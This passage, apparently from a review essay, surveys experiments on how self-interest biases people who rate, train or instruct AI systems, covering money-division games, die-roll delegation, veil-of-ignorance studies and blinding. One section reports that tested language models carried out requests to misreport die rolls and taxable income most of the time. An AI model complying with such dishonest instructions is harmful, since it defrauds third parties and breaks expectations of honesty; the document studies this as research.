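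Utz's experiments were not a strong test of whether a personal stake biases judgment. No participant received a loan decision, and a slightly better chance of getting a loan you can't repay is a doubtful benefit. Many participants also misread the figures. In the first experiment, only 47% of those shown the algorithm that favored men correctly identified whom it favored. Utz suggests another reason self-interest might have had little effect. People who prefer pay by results to equal pay can appeal to a respectable principle, but a principle that justifies favoring men for loans is harder to find. If she is right, raters with a stake should be most biased when reasonable people could defend either answer, as in the earlier experiments on pay and bargaining.

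### Convenient beliefs about an AI

Raters may also misjudge an AI's responsibility or competence when it suits them. Dong and Bocian asked participants to imagine that a self-driving Tesla had hit a pedestrian after its owner chose an "Assertive" driving mode. On a scale from −50 to 50, where lower scores meant harsher judgments, participants gave the owner an average of −32.6 when they imagined being the owner and −36.0 when they imagined the owner was someone called Alex. They also credited the car with more agency, such as the ability to sense its surroundings, when they imagined it was their own.

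In a second experiment, an AI called Delphi gave advice about someone who kept $8 out of $10 and gave a partner $2. When Delphi had called the split ethical, participants scored their own imagined selfishness at −11.6 and another person's at −20.8. When Delphi had called it unethical, they judged themselves more harshly than the other person (−18.2 versus −12.9). Participants used the AI's approval to excuse themselves, and seemed to lose that excuse when it disapproved. No money was at stake in either experiment, and participants had not chosen the behavior they were judging.

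People also sometimes use an AI to avoid responsibility for a real choice. In *Trusting machines with morality* (Hüholt and Szech, 2026), participants could choose between donating a mosquito net for one child and vitamin A supplements for seven children, or delegate the decision. In the larger of two studies, with representative samples from Germany and the United States, 27.8% delegated when the decision would go to an AI and 18.3% when it would go to another participant. The donation did not affect anyone's pay, so the personal benefit was relief from a difficult decision.

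Hüholt and Szech tested whether people convinced themselves to trust the AI by comparing real decisions, one in ten of which led to a donation, with hypothetical ones. Participants who could delegate to an AI rated AI's ability to make such decisions at an average of 2.81 out of 5 when the decision was real and 2.63 when it was hypothetical. Among those who could delegate only to a human, the average rating was 2.47 in both cases. This supports the idea that people adjusted their beliefs to justify delegating, although the effect was small. The hypothetical version also changed the task, because participants knew they would never have to choose between the charities.

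Money can make delegating more attractive. In *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, Tontrup and Sprigman let people involve ChatGPT in dividing $10 between themselves and a recipient. Those who delegated acted more in their own interest and felt less moral discomfort.

These distortions can bias ratings of an AI in opposite directions. A user who wants to hand over a difficult decision has a reason to overrate the AI's judgment. If the decision turns out badly, the same user has a reason to blame the AI. Ratings collected before and after the outcome could therefore differ even if the AI's answers were equally good.

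### From fairness ratings to preference data

These results apply most directly to systems that learn from the people they make decisions about. A bank might ask loan applicants whether its algorithm treated them fairly, or a platform might ask users to rate its decisions to remove their posts. Wang and colleagues warn that anyone who evaluates fairness through user feedback has to consider whether the outcome favored the user. Otherwise, a developer could improve the ratings by approving more of the people who give feedback, without making the decisions any fairer to everyone else.

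The size of the effect is harder to apply to RLHF, which mostly uses comparisons between answers. Wang and colleagues' figures imply that, if one worker who passed and one who failed were picked at random, the one who passed would rate the algorithm higher about 70% of the time. If a single rater chose a favorable algorithm over an unfavorable one at the same rate, the benefit term in the Bradley-Terry formula would be about 0.85. That is close to the value of 1 that made raters prefer the worse answer in the earlier worked example.

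This translation is rough because each worker saw only one algorithm and one result. Seeing two options side by side could make the conflict between fairness and self-interest obvious, and some raters would try to correct for it, but it could also make the more profitable option easier to identify. Comparisons also remove differences in how generously people use a rating scale, so a bias of the same size could determine more choices.

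Many paid raters compare chatbot answers that will never affect them, and nothing in these experiments suggests that those raters would show this bias. Participants also mostly judged decisions about money, jobs or qualifications, where it was easier to see who benefited than when a chatbot flatters a user.

Slowing raters down may not help either. Miazek and Bocian (2025) report in *The self-interest bias in moral character judgment persists* that when people judge other people, the bias does not depend on how much spare mental capacity they have. Developers also cannot rely on raters being less biased when they judge an AI than when they judge a person. If that difference exists because people see less of a mind in an AI and like it less, it should shrink for a chatbot that seems thoughtful and friendly.

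None of the researchers trained a model on the ratings, so the experiments cannot show how much of the bias would carry over to a trained model's behavior. Most participants also had no reason to think their answers would affect what an AI did next. People who know they are training an AI might take more care to be fair, or they might see an opportunity to make it serve them.

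## Training an AI with one's own money at stake

Economists and psychologists have tested both possibilities by paying people for choices that also train or instruct an AI. Many of these experiments use two games about dividing money. In the dictator game, one player chooses a division and the other player, the receiver, has no say. In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a division and a responder accepts or rejects it. If the responder rejects it, both players get nothing. A responder who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, but people often reject offers below about 30% of the total.

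In these games, the AI learns from what people do with money, whereas in RLHF it learns from their opinions of its answers. But the participants face a similar conflict of interest, since one choice can both earn them money and shape a system that will decide for someone else.

### Teaching an algorithm to divide money

In *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Intergenerational Responsibility*, Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval (2022) recruited 322 students in Frankfurt for an online experiment. Each student earned 1,200 points, worth €12, by completing five tedious search tasks. The researchers then paired the students and assigned one member of each pair to be the dictator, who chose 30 times between two divisions of points. The selfish option always gave the dictator at least as much as the other option.

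An algorithm learned from these choices and made a 31st choice for the dictator. The algorithm was a random forest, a standard method that combines the predictions of simple decision trees. Each pair received the payout from one of the 30 choices, picked at random, plus the payout from the algorithm's decision. The dictators knew this in advance, so they had good reason to care what the algorithm learned.

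In the simplest version, the algorithm decided only for the dictator's own pair. In another, the dictator's choices also supplied half of the training data for an algorithm that would decide for a later pair of students. In a third, the original dictator and receiver would each also receive half as much as the later player in the same role. The researchers then added a 50% chance that these extra payments would swap, so the original dictator might receive half of the later receiver's amount. The final version had no later pair, but the dictator and receiver might swap their own payouts from the algorithm's decision.

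| Whom the algorithm decided for | Dictators | Selfish choices in all games | Generous choices when interests conflicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own pair | 34 | 70.3% | 34.0% |
| Own pair and a later pair | 34 | 71.1% | 31.7% |
| Both pairs, with a stake in the later result | 30 | 73.0% | 27.0% |
| Both pairs, with a stake that might swap | 31 | 58.7% | 51.6% |
| Own pair, with payouts that might swap | 32 | 63.9% | 41.8% |

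The last column covers games where one option was better for the dictator and the other for the receiver. A generous choice did not always make the division more equal, because the dictator sometimes had less than the receiver under both options.

Neither telling dictators that their choices would affect a later pair nor giving them a stake in that pair's result had a detectable effect. But among dictators with such a stake, the possibility of a swap nearly doubled the share of generous choices, from 27% to 52%.

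Some of this generosity is self-interest, since a dictator who might end up with the receiver's payout should want the receiver to do well. Suppose an option gives the dictator D and the receiver R, and the algorithm copies the dictator's choice. If the pair's own payouts might swap, a purely selfish dictator expects D from the direct choice and ½(D + R) from the algorithm, for a total of 1.5D + 0.5R. The receiver's money then has 25% of the weight. If only the payments from the later pair might swap, the dictator expects 2D from the original pair's two payouts and half of ½(D + R) from the later pair, for a total of 2.25D + 0.25R. The receiver's money then has 10% of the weight.

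Dictators were more generous when the later payments might swap than when their own pair's payouts might swap, although self-interest should have had the opposite effect. Klockmann and colleagues used all the choices to estimate the weight that a typical dictator gave to the receiver's money. A possible swap in the later payments raised that weight by 0.29 when the dictator had less than the receiver and by 0.16 when the dictator had more. A possible swap within the original pair raised it by only 0.04 and 0.10 in the same two cases, and both increases could be due to chance.

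The researchers suggest that dictators felt responsible for the later pair once they could be harmed themselves. Not knowing which side they would end up on may have helped them consider both. This explanation depends on a difference between the two swap versions that was no longer significant at the 5% level after correction for multiple tests. The effect of adding a swap to the stake in the later pair remained significant, but that change gave dictators a financial reason to be generous, so the result is weak evidence that they cared about strangers.

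### When each person supplies little of the data

Reward models usually learn from many people, each with little influence on the result. Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Diffused Pivotality*, tested whether having less influence makes people more selfish. They compared the 34 dictators who had trained an algorithm alone, for their own pair, with two new groups. In one group, 29 dictators each supplied 1% of the training data, and 99 earlier participants supplied the rest. In the other, 34 dictators each supplied half of the data.

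Dictators who trained the algorithm alone made the selfish choice 70.3% of the time, compared with 79.2% for those who supplied 1% of the data and 77.3% for those who supplied half. When the two players' interests conflicted, dictators who trained the algorithm alone made the generous choice 34% of the time, compared with about 20% in the other two groups. This difference is a shift of about 0.7 toward the selfish option on the log-odds scale of the Bradley-Terry formula, larger than B's 0.5 advantage over A in the earlier worked example.

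Sharing the training with one other person had about the same effect as sharing it with 99. People may therefore feel less responsible as soon as someone else is also responsible, and large datasets may be only one case of this problem.

Dictators who supply less of the data also have less financial interest in what the algorithm learns. To separate this effect from that of responsibility, the researchers had another 30 dictators train an algorithm that decided only for a different pair, while a stranger's choices trained the algorithm that decided for them. These dictators were fully responsible for their algorithm's decision but had no money at stake in it. They made the selfish choice 70.9% of the time, almost exactly as often as dictators who trained an algorithm for themselves.

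Klockmann and colleagues conclude that responsibility matters more than the financial incentive. But the groups were small, and the published standard errors imply a 95% confidence interval for the effect of removing the stake of about 7 points less selfish to 9 points more. The study could therefore have missed a moderate effect in either direction.

The comparison with the shared-data groups also depends on the 34 people who serve as the baseline for both papers. If they were unusually generous, the effect of sharing would look too large. That seems unlikely, because they chose almost the same way as the dictators who trained an algorithm only for others and those who merely knew that a later pair would be affected.

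Dictators may also excuse their own selfishness by assuming that others are selfish. The researchers paid dictators to guess what an algorithm trained on other people's choices would do in three test cases. For each additional selfish decision they predicted, their own share of selfish choices was about 9 percentage points higher. But selfish people may expect others to resemble them, so this correlation does not show that the beliefs changed anyone's behavior.

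In the published version of the study, Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval (2025) report that the shift in behavior carried over to the trained algorithms, which favored selfish decisions. This is unsurprising, since in the working paper a random forest trained on 24 of a dictator's choices predicted the other six with about 84% accuracy. A hundred trainers who each supply 1% of the data will produce a selfish algorithm if they all excuse their selfish choices on the grounds that one trainer's share makes almost no difference.

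Paid raters also supply a tiny part of a large dataset, so they too may feel little responsibility for the result. But in these experiments, every selfish choice could earn the dictator money immediately, whatever the algorithm learned. Contractors who earn the same wage for either answer don't have that incentive. The effect is more likely among raters who benefit directly, and among contractors it might appear as carelessness instead of selfishness.

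### Giving up money to teach an AI fairness

In the ultimatum game, people have given up small sums to make an AI fairer. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023), in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, had online participants respond to 24 offers of $1 to $6 out of $10, half from an AI and half from another person. The researchers told some participants that their responses would train an AI they would meet in a later session. These participants saw a webcam icon and a written reminder with each offer. The control group was told nothing about training.

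The 110 trainers rejected unfair offers ($1 to $3) more often than the 103 people in the control group. The two groups accepted offers of $4 or more about equally often.

This sacrifice could still be self-interested, because a fair proposer benefits the responder who trained it. Participants received 5% of their earnings from one randomly chosen round, so an unfair offer was worth at most 15 cents, and rejecting all twelve would have cost a participant only 5 cents on average. The bonus rate would rise to 15% in the later session, where an AI that had learned to offer $5 instead of $2 would be worth an extra 45 cents in the round that counted. A participant who cared only about money could reasonably have rejected the low offers as an investment.

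The second experiment removed that benefit for some trainers. The researchers told 127 participants that they would meet the AI they trained and 107 that only other people would. Another 101 formed the control group. Both groups of trainers rejected more unfair offers than the control group did, and the two trainer groups did not differ significantly from each other. This time the trainers also rejected more fair offers, probably because they were less willing to accept $4.

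Treiman and colleagues conclude that people want AI to be fair even if only others will benefit. They also suggest that trainers may have taught a fair AI for other people because they expected those people to do the same for them. Another possible explanation is that the webcam icon, which only the trainers saw, made them feel watched. People who feel watched may reject a humiliating offer whether or not an AI is learning from them.

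Trainers who reject an offer they would otherwise accept give misleading evidence about their ordinary behavior. If they do it to influence the AI, they are misreporting strategically, though with a generous aim. This might help an AI designed to make fair offers, but an AI designed to predict what people will accept would learn the wrong threshold. Treiman and colleagues did not tell participants how the AI would learn, so participants had to guess how their rejections would affect it.

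The change in behavior can outlast the training. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five experiments in which people again changed their responses to teach an AI to make fair proposals, whether or not they could benefit directly. When the researchers later invited participants to play again and told them that their responses would no longer train an AI, the former trainers kept up their new behavior.

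If people had rejected offers only to influence the AI, they should have stopped once the training ended. The researchers think that rejecting unfair offers had become a habit. Participants may also have wanted to be consistent, or doubted that the training had really ended. *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, an article from the researchers' university, WashU, reports that each experiment had roughly 200 to 300 participants and that the researchers did not ask about their motives. Wouter Kool, one of the three researchers, suggested that the experiment may just have brought out a natural tendency to reject unfair offers without much thought about the consequences.

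*Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025) reports three later experiments that reversed the financial incentive. Participants trained an AI responder instead of a proposer. Some learned that it would respond to their own proposals in a later session, and others that it would respond to other people's. An AI that accepted unfair offers would let the first group keep most of the money when they made proposals to it. They still rejected unfair offers, although accepting them would have earned them money both immediately and later through the AI.

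This is better evidence against self-interest than the earlier experiments, because teaching fairness could now cost the trainer money in both sessions. Treiman and colleagues interpret it as a sign that people relied on intuition instead of deliberately maximizing their earnings. But people can also think carefully and still prefer fairness to a few cents, so rejecting the money does not prove that they acted on intuition.

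### Profiting from a vague instruction

People are much less honest when they can have an AI cheat for them without saying exactly how. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) asked 597 Americans to report ten die rolls shown on a screen. Each report earned 1 to 6 cents, depending on the number reported. Honest reports would earn 35 cents in total, and reporting a six every time would earn 60.

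One group reported their die rolls themselves. The others had a simple program report for them, and the researchers varied how they controlled it. Some wrote a rule for each number, such as "if the roll is 2, report 2." Others chose one of three training datasets: one with honest reports, one with occasional cheating and one with only sixes. The rest set a seven-position dial that ran from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit."

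| How the participant reported | Approximate share who were honest |
|---|---|
| In person | 95% |
| By writing rules | 75% |
| By choosing training data | 50% |
| By setting a goal | 15% |

A second experiment with 801 people let participants choose between delegating and reporting for themselves. About half delegated, and the results for those who did were almost the same.

Köbis and colleagues argue that vague controls make cheating easier because people can avoid seeing themselves as dishonest. Someone who turns a dial toward profit doesn't have to state the lie, as they would by writing "if the roll is 2, report 6". The participants probably understood the training data, since a separate group could usually predict what a program trained on each dataset would do.

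The very low figure for the dial is partly due to how the researchers counted honesty. Only one of the seven positions qualified as honest, so people who set the dial at random would have counted as honest about 14% of the time. Someone who chose a position next to "maximize accuracy" counted as a partial cheat. But the main findings held when the researchers analyzed the reported numbers instead of these categories, and when they changed the labels on the dial.

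Participants in this experiment chose training data, which is more like a developer selecting examples than a rater comparing answers. In another test, closer to rating, the researchers showed people the past die-roll reports of several human or machine agents and let them pick one to report on their behalf. People preferred dishonest agents, whether human or machine, and were more likely to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest human. A developer who learned from these selections would conclude that users want a dishonest system.

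People choose human agents in a similar way. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* describes an experiment by Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber in which participants in a modified dictator game could have an agent divide money for them. Participants tended to pick the agents who would give away the least.

Written instructions to a language model produced less cheating than the dial or the datasets. When 390 people wrote instructions for the die-roll task, they classified about 25% of their own instructions as requests to cheat, a share similar to that under explicit rules. They did not ask machines to cheat significantly more often than they asked people to. In a further experiment, participants reported their earnings for a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross. Those who instructed a machine wanted it to declare 82.9% of the income, versus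 85.0% for those who instructed a person.

The behavior of the human and AI agents differed far more than the instructions they received. Human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of the requests for full cheating across the two tasks, even though refusing cost them money. The language models complied about 95% of the time in the die-roll task and 60% in the tax task. The models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now old, so these rates may not apply to current ones. Compliance fell most when a message at the end of the user's instructions explicitly forbade the model to misreport. General reminders about honesty reduced it less reliably.

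A human assistant can resist a self-interested instruction. Someone who controls the training of a program that simply fits the data or pursues the chosen goal faces no such resistance, and so has more opportunity to profit.

### When trainers choose fairness over money

The dictator and ultimatum experiments conflict less than they seem to, because they make different comparisons. Treiman and colleagues compared people who were training an AI with people who were not. Every dictator in the Frankfurt experiments trained an algorithm, so those experiments cannot show whether training made people fairer or more selfish.

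Neither research group detected a difference between how people trained an AI that would decide for them and how they trained one that would decide only for others. This comparison comes closest to isolating a stake in the AI's later behavior, but both designs could have hidden an effect. The dictators' choices could also earn them money directly, which may have mattered more to them than what the algorithm learned. In the 2023 ultimatum experiment, a fair AI served the trainer's interests as well as other people's, so self-interest and fairness favored the same response.

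A responder who rejects $2 out of $10 refuses to be treated badly and denies the proposer $8, while a dictator who chooses generously gives up an advantage that nobody else can take away. The same person could reject unfair offers as a responder and make selfish choices as a dictator. This suggests that trainers are better at teaching an AI not to exploit people in their own position than at teaching it not to exploit others for the trainers' benefit. The 2025 experiments with an AI responder are a partial exception because trainers passed up a chance to exploit a compliant AI, though they could have taken that chance only by accepting insulting offers themselves.

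Small sums alone do not explain the results. Treiman and colleagues cite evidence that people accept more unfair offers when more money is at stake, so their trainers might have been less principled if rejecting an offer had cost $15 instead of 15 cents. But the participants who reported die rolls could gain at most 25 cents by cheating, and many still cheated. The money came from the researchers, not from another participant, which may have made cheating seem harmless.

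Several of the findings relate to responsibility. Selfish choices became more common when someone else supplied part of the data, and cheating became more common when people could set a goal and leave the details to a machine. The trainers who gave up money saw a reminder with every offer that an AI was learning from them. None of these experiments separated the reminder from the webcam icon and the knowledge of being in a training study, so its own effect is unknown. Reminding raters that their individual answers matter is cheap enough to be worth trying, and Klockmann and colleagues recommend it for companies whose employees supply training data. They don't think it would be enough, and would also build explicit ethical principles into the system.

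The die-roll results suggest that the people who set a system's objectives deserve at least as much attention as the raters. A product manager whose bonus depends on how long people use a chatbot could ask for "engagement" without asking for flattery. Having to write down which answers should score higher, and why, would make the conflict of interest harder to ignore. But about a quarter of participants still cheated when they had to write explicit rules, so this would reduce the problem without eliminating it.

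Trainers can also have motives unrelated to money or fairness. In 2016, Twitter users deliberately taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post racist and anti-Semitic messages, and Microsoft shut it down within 16 hours. Mathematical models of strategic raters can include such motives. But Treiman and colleagues point out that earlier work of this kind assumed people respond optimally to an algorithm, which real trainers often don't.

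In the Frankfurt experiments, dictators became clearly more generous only when they had a stake in the later pair's result and might end up with the receiver's share. A rater who expects always to be the landlord, lender or employer does not face that risk. Developers cannot easily make such raters switch places with tenants, borrowers or employees, but they can ask people to choose an AI's rules before learning which position they will hold.

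## Choosing an AI's rules without knowing one's own position

The philosopher John Rawls made this approach famous in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), where he imagined people choosing the principles of their society behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing whether they would be rich or poor, healthy or ill. They could still be selfish, but they couldn't tilt the rules in their own favor. Rawls expected them to make the worst position as good as possible, a strategy known as maximin. The economist John Harsanyi predicted that they would choose the rules with the greatest total benefit, because someone with an equal chance of holding any position does best, on average, when the total is largest.

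Suppose four people harvest 4, 8, 14 and 20 trees, and an AI can add either 4 trees for the person with the fewest or 10 for the person with the most. Helping the person with the fewest raises the smallest harvest to 8 and the average to 12.5. Helping the person with the most leaves the smallest harvest at 4 but raises the average to 14. Rawls's reasoning favors the first option and Harsanyi's the second.

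Developers often cannot find raters who have no stake in the AI's behavior, but the veil of ignorance is a way of getting raters to choose as if they had none.

### Four fields and an AI assistant

Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) turned this choice into an online game and recruited 2,508 people for the five studies in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice*. Each participant harvested trees in a group of four, with a separate field for each member, and expected a bonus for every tree they harvested. The researchers assigned the fields at random, and some had many more trees than others. The other three group members were bots, although in four of the studies the researchers said they were people.

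Each participant anonymously chose a rule for an AI assistant that would add to some of the harvests. One rule was to collect trees for "the players who are most disadvantaged", and the other was to "collect as many trees as possible", which meant helping people with dense fields, where the AI could harvest more. Some participants chose after learning which field they had, and the others chose before. The table compares how often the two groups chose the rule that helped the worst-off.

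| Study | Design | Participants analyzed | Odds ratio, veil against no veil (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic game | 209 | 9.3 (2.7 to 37.6) |
| 2 | Larger repeat | 776 | 2.6 (1.5 to 4.5) |
| 3 | Participants harvested by moving a figure on screen | 707 | 2.2 (1.2 to 4.0) |
| 4 | Participants knew the others were bots | 213 | 4.5 (1.4 to 16.8) |
| 5 | Neutral labels, "Principle A" and "Principle B" | 196 | No significant effect (p = 0.21) |

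If half of a group would choose a rule anyway, an odds ratio of 2.6 raises the share to 72%, and one of 9.3 raises it to 90%. The two largest studies found the smallest effects and are probably more reliable.

In study 5, participants saw bar charts of the outcomes but no description of the rules. Weidinger and colleagues think people need words to reason about principles. Another possibility is that the word "disadvantaged" invites sympathy, and the veil works partly by giving people a reason to act on that sympathy. With only 196 participants, the study could easily have missed an effect as large as those in studies 2 and 3.

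Most participants behind the veil chose the rule that helped the worst-off, even though the other rule offered a higher average bonus. They may have feared ending up with a poor field or wanted to be fair. Weidinger and colleagues favor the fairness explanation. In study 1, participants' general attitudes to risk explained 6.5% of the variation in choices behind the veil, while mentions of fairness in their explanations accounted for 51.2%. But participants gave these explanations after choosing, and someone who had picked the rule out of caution could still describe it as fair. The veil also had an effect in study 4, where participants knew that no other person could benefit.

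An earlier experiment by Hannah Schildberg-Hörisch separates the two motives better. Weidinger and colleagues report that her participants, behind the veil, gave more priority to the worst-off when their decision also affected other people than when it affected only themselves. Participants would fear a bad outcome for themselves equally in both cases, so at least part of the priority they gave the worst-off came from concern for others.

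After the harvest, the researchers randomly drew a new field for each participant and asked which rule they would choose for another, hypothetical round. Some people who had benefited from the worst-off rule now had a rich field and would do better under the other rule. In study 2, 66% of those who had originally chosen behind the veil kept the worst-off rule, compared with 30% of those who had known their position.

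Weidinger and colleagues conclude that people are more likely to stand by choices they make behind the veil. But the two groups had different reasons for choosing the rule. Someone who knew they had a poor field could choose it for the money, and would naturally drop it after moving to a rich one, while nobody behind the veil could choose it for that reason. The veil may therefore have excluded opportunistic supporters without strengthening anyone's commitment. It also did not make people more likely to keep the other rule. Among those who had chosen to maximize the harvest and would now lose by it, 29% of the veil group and 33% of the others kept their choice.

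Even so, a developer might reasonably prefer a rule whose supporters don't abandon it when their circumstances change.

### Cars that might sacrifice their passengers

When people's safety conflicts, the same person can want an AI to follow one rule for everyone else and another for themselves. In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015) ran six online surveys about a self-driving car that must either hit a group of pedestrians or swerve and kill its own passenger. In one survey of 182 Americans, 76% thought it more moral for the car to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians.

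Participants were much less keen to buy a car that minimized deaths. When they imagined riding with a family member, their median likelihood of buying one was 19 on a 100-point scale, against 50 for a car that protected its passengers. In another survey, the median likelihood of buying a self-driving car was 59 without regulation and 21 if the government required it to minimize deaths. Self-driving cars could prevent many ordinary accidents, so Bonnefon and colleagues warn that by delaying their adoption, such a law might cause more deaths than it prevented.

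A developer who asked only future passengers or only pedestrians how a self-driving car should behave would get a biased answer. *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas* reports that people's preferences depended strongly on whether they took the perspective of a passenger, a pedestrian or an observer.

*Veil-Of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good* (Huang, Greene and Bazerman, 2019) tested whether an imagined veil changes such judgments. Its seven experiments had 6,261 participants and covered several dilemmas, including the self-driving car. In one version, participants imagined a 1 in 10 chance of being the passenger and a 9 in 10 chance of being one of nine pedestrians. They said what they would want the car to do from a purely selfish point of view. Then they read the dilemma without the odds and judged whether it was acceptable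 to program cars to minimize deaths.

A comparison group did the same exercise with the odds reversed, so that each person had a 9 in 10 chance of being the passenger. This group also had to think about probabilities and other people's perspectives, but not impartially. Participants who had imagined the veil were more favorable than the comparison group to cars that minimized deaths. However, the reversed odds may have pushed the comparison group toward protecting passengers, so the difference could overstate the veil's effect. Other experiments in the series compared the veil with no exercise and also found that it shifted judgments toward the greater good.

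Martin, Kusev and colleagues (2021), in *Moral Decision Making*, object that this veil encourages selfishness. Participants are instructed to answer in their own interest, and the odds make that answer obvious, since each has a 90% chance of surviving if the car swerves and a 10% chance if it doesn't. Participants who choose to minimize deaths could therefore simply be protecting themselves.

In their own experiments, Martin and colleagues gave participants an even chance of being the passenger or a pedestrian, so each had a 50% chance of dying whatever the car did. Participants still favored minimizing deaths. They also became more willing to buy and ride in a car that did so, which closed the gap between what they approved of and what they wanted for themselves. Self-interest cannot easily explain these results, although participants did not have to actually buy a car.

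Even odds between roles do not weight people equally, though. With one passenger and ten pedestrians, there is a 50% chance of being the passenger and a 5% chance of being any particular pedestrian, so the passenger's life counts ten times as much as each pedestrian's. Huang's version treats every person equally, but it makes the selfish answer the same as the impartial one. Martin's version separates the two answers but overweights the passenger.

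### Removing bias or adding a moral view

The veil led people to help the worst-off in the harvesting game and to save the larger number in the car dilemma. In *Moral reasoning behind the veil of ignorance*, Bruno, Spoto and colleagues (2023) let 239 Italians choose between these principles in a single dilemma with one passenger, three pedestrians and stated chances of survival. Protecting the passenger gave the passenger and one pedestrian a 99% chance and the other two pedestrians 1%. Minimizing deaths gave the passenger a 1% chance and each pedestrian 99%. A maximin option spread the risk so that everyone had at least a 38% chance.

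Participants answered three times. They first saw the four survival chances without knowing which belonged to the passenger. Next they saw everyone's role but not their own. Finally, the researchers told half of them that they were the passenger and the other half that they were a pedestrian whom the car would save by minimizing deaths. The second column gives the expected number of survivors for each option.

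| Option | Survivors out of four | All roles hidden | Only own role hidden | As passenger | As pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protect the passenger | 2.00 | 3.8% | 6.3% | 28.3% | 5.0% |
| Minimize deaths | 2.98 | 63.6% | 51.9% | 27.5% | 72.3% |
| Spread the risk | 2.08 | 32.6% | 41.8% | 44.2% | 22.7% |

Bruno and colleagues had expected Rawls's maximin rule to do best when all roles were hidden, and minimizing deaths to do best when participants could see everyone's role but their own. Instead, participants shifted toward maximin when they could see the others' roles. A purely selfish person with an equal chance of being anyone had no reason to switch, because the survival chances were the same. Naming the roles seems to have made people more willing to spread the risk, although some may have changed their minds because they were answering a second time.

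So people behind the veil do not always choose the same moral theory. Their choice depends heavily on what is at stake, how the researcher describes the positions, and which options they have. Weidinger and colleagues offered only two rules, and they note that earlier experiments by Norman Frohlich and colleagues found support for a hybrid rule that guarantees everyone a minimum and then maximizes the rest.

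The way the veil is set up can still favor one moral view. Greene, Huang and Bazerman (2022), in *Redirecting Rawlsian Reasoning Toward the Greater Good*, argue that their findings support consequentialism, the view that the results of an action determine whether it is right. But people who have an equal chance of being anyone in an accident, and who care only about surviving, will choose to save the larger number, so the equal odds already contain much of that conclusion. Harsanyi's veil includes equal odds, while Rawls's withholds the information people would need to calculate their chances. *The Intensive Care Lifeboat*, which discusses scarce treatment for newborns, points out that philosophers also disagree about what people behind a veil would choose in medicine.

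The best evidence that imagining a veil of ignorance can reduce bias comes from a dilemma about ventilators. In *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning mitigates self-serving bias*, Huang, Bernhard and colleagues (2021) asked participants whether a doctor could give the last ventilator to a 25-year-old instead of a 65-year-old who had arrived moments earlier. Whoever received it would live to 80. Before answering, half of the participants imagined having an even chance of being either patient and said what they would want the doctor to do.

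In the larger of two studies, approval of saving the younger patient varied widely by age among people who did not do this exercise, and hardly at all among those who did. Among people aged 60 or over, 33% of those who did not do the exercise approved, compared with 62% of those who did. The corresponding figures were 47% and 61% for people aged 31 to 59, and 66% and 62% for those aged 18 to 30.

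Huang and colleagues conclude that the veil eliminated self-serving bias among older participants. That is plausible, but young people also have a stake in the question. If both groups had been biased, removing the bias should have lowered support for saving the younger patient among the young as well as raising it among the old. Perhaps the young were not biased, or perhaps the exercise pushed everyone toward saving the younger patient, which offset the effect of any reduction in the young participants' bias. The instructions said that the 25-year-old would gain 55 years and the 65-year-old only 15. Behind the veil, a participant with an equal chance of being either patient would therefore gain an average of 27.5 years if the younger patient were saved and 7.5 if the older one were.

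The researchers also could not randomly assign people's ages. Older people may put more value on waiting one's turn for reasons unrelated to their own survival. If so, the veil changed a sincere moral view as well as a bias.

Many participants found the veil hard to understand. About 45% of those in the veil group failed at least one comprehension check, compared with 13% of the others, although the veil group had an extra check to pass. The main analysis excluded everyone who failed a check, so the 62% figure comes from only 37 older participants. When the researchers included everyone, approval among older people in the veil group was 55%, still a large increase.

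### Real and imagined ignorance

People in the harvesting game did not know which field they had, whereas those in the car and ventilator studies knew who they were and had to pretend otherwise. Pretending is much easier to arrange but may be less effective. In the library study, a waived fine biased students' judgments only when it was real. By the same logic, pretending not to know one's position might not remove the effect of a real stake.

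These experiments cannot settle the question because none compared real and imagined ignorance in the same decision. The imagined veil has also had only an easy test, because participants' own interests were not at stake. No participant was waiting for a ventilator, and although one of the 2019 experiments involved a real donation, participants were choosing between a more effective charity and a less effective one.

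Bruno's results suggest that people can quickly abandon an impartial choice once they learn their own position. About 52% of participants wanted the car to minimize deaths when they did not know their role, but only 27.5% of those who became the passenger still did. In the harvesting game, by contrast, 66% of the veil group kept the worst-off rule when it no longer suited them. The comparison is rough, since losing a small hypothetical bonus is easier to accept than one's own hypothetical death. The passengers also did not become completely selfish, since fewer than a third chose the option that would almost certainly save them.

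When people's positions are not yet settled, having them choose an AI's rules at that point is safer than asking them later to imagine not knowing their positions. A hospital could let nurses choose how an AI will allocate night shifts before anyone knows which weeks they will need off. A university could ask students to approve an algorithm for assigning project topics before they have picked their favorites. This method does not work for people who already know whether they are landlords or tenants.

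Sometimes it is possible to hide who benefits instead. Hertwig, Herzog and Kozyreva (2023), in *Blinding to Circumvent Human Biases*, treat such blinding as a practical method related to Rawls's veil of ignorance. Orchestras audition musicians behind a screen, and journals hide authors' and reviewers' names from each other. US courts generally exclude a defendant's criminal record when deciding guilt but use it in sentencing. People can also choose to blind themselves, as some did after German reunification when they declined to read the files the East German secret police had kept on them. They included the novelist Günter Grass, and they did not want to judge an informant whose reasons they could not know.

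AI researchers use blinding in some comparisons. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), three raters compared 150 pairs of answers from a model before and after further training. The researchers put the answers in random order and did not tell the raters which version wrote each answer. An engineer who hopes the newer version is better could rate answers under the same conditions, much as people in the lawsuit experiments judged the case before learning their side.

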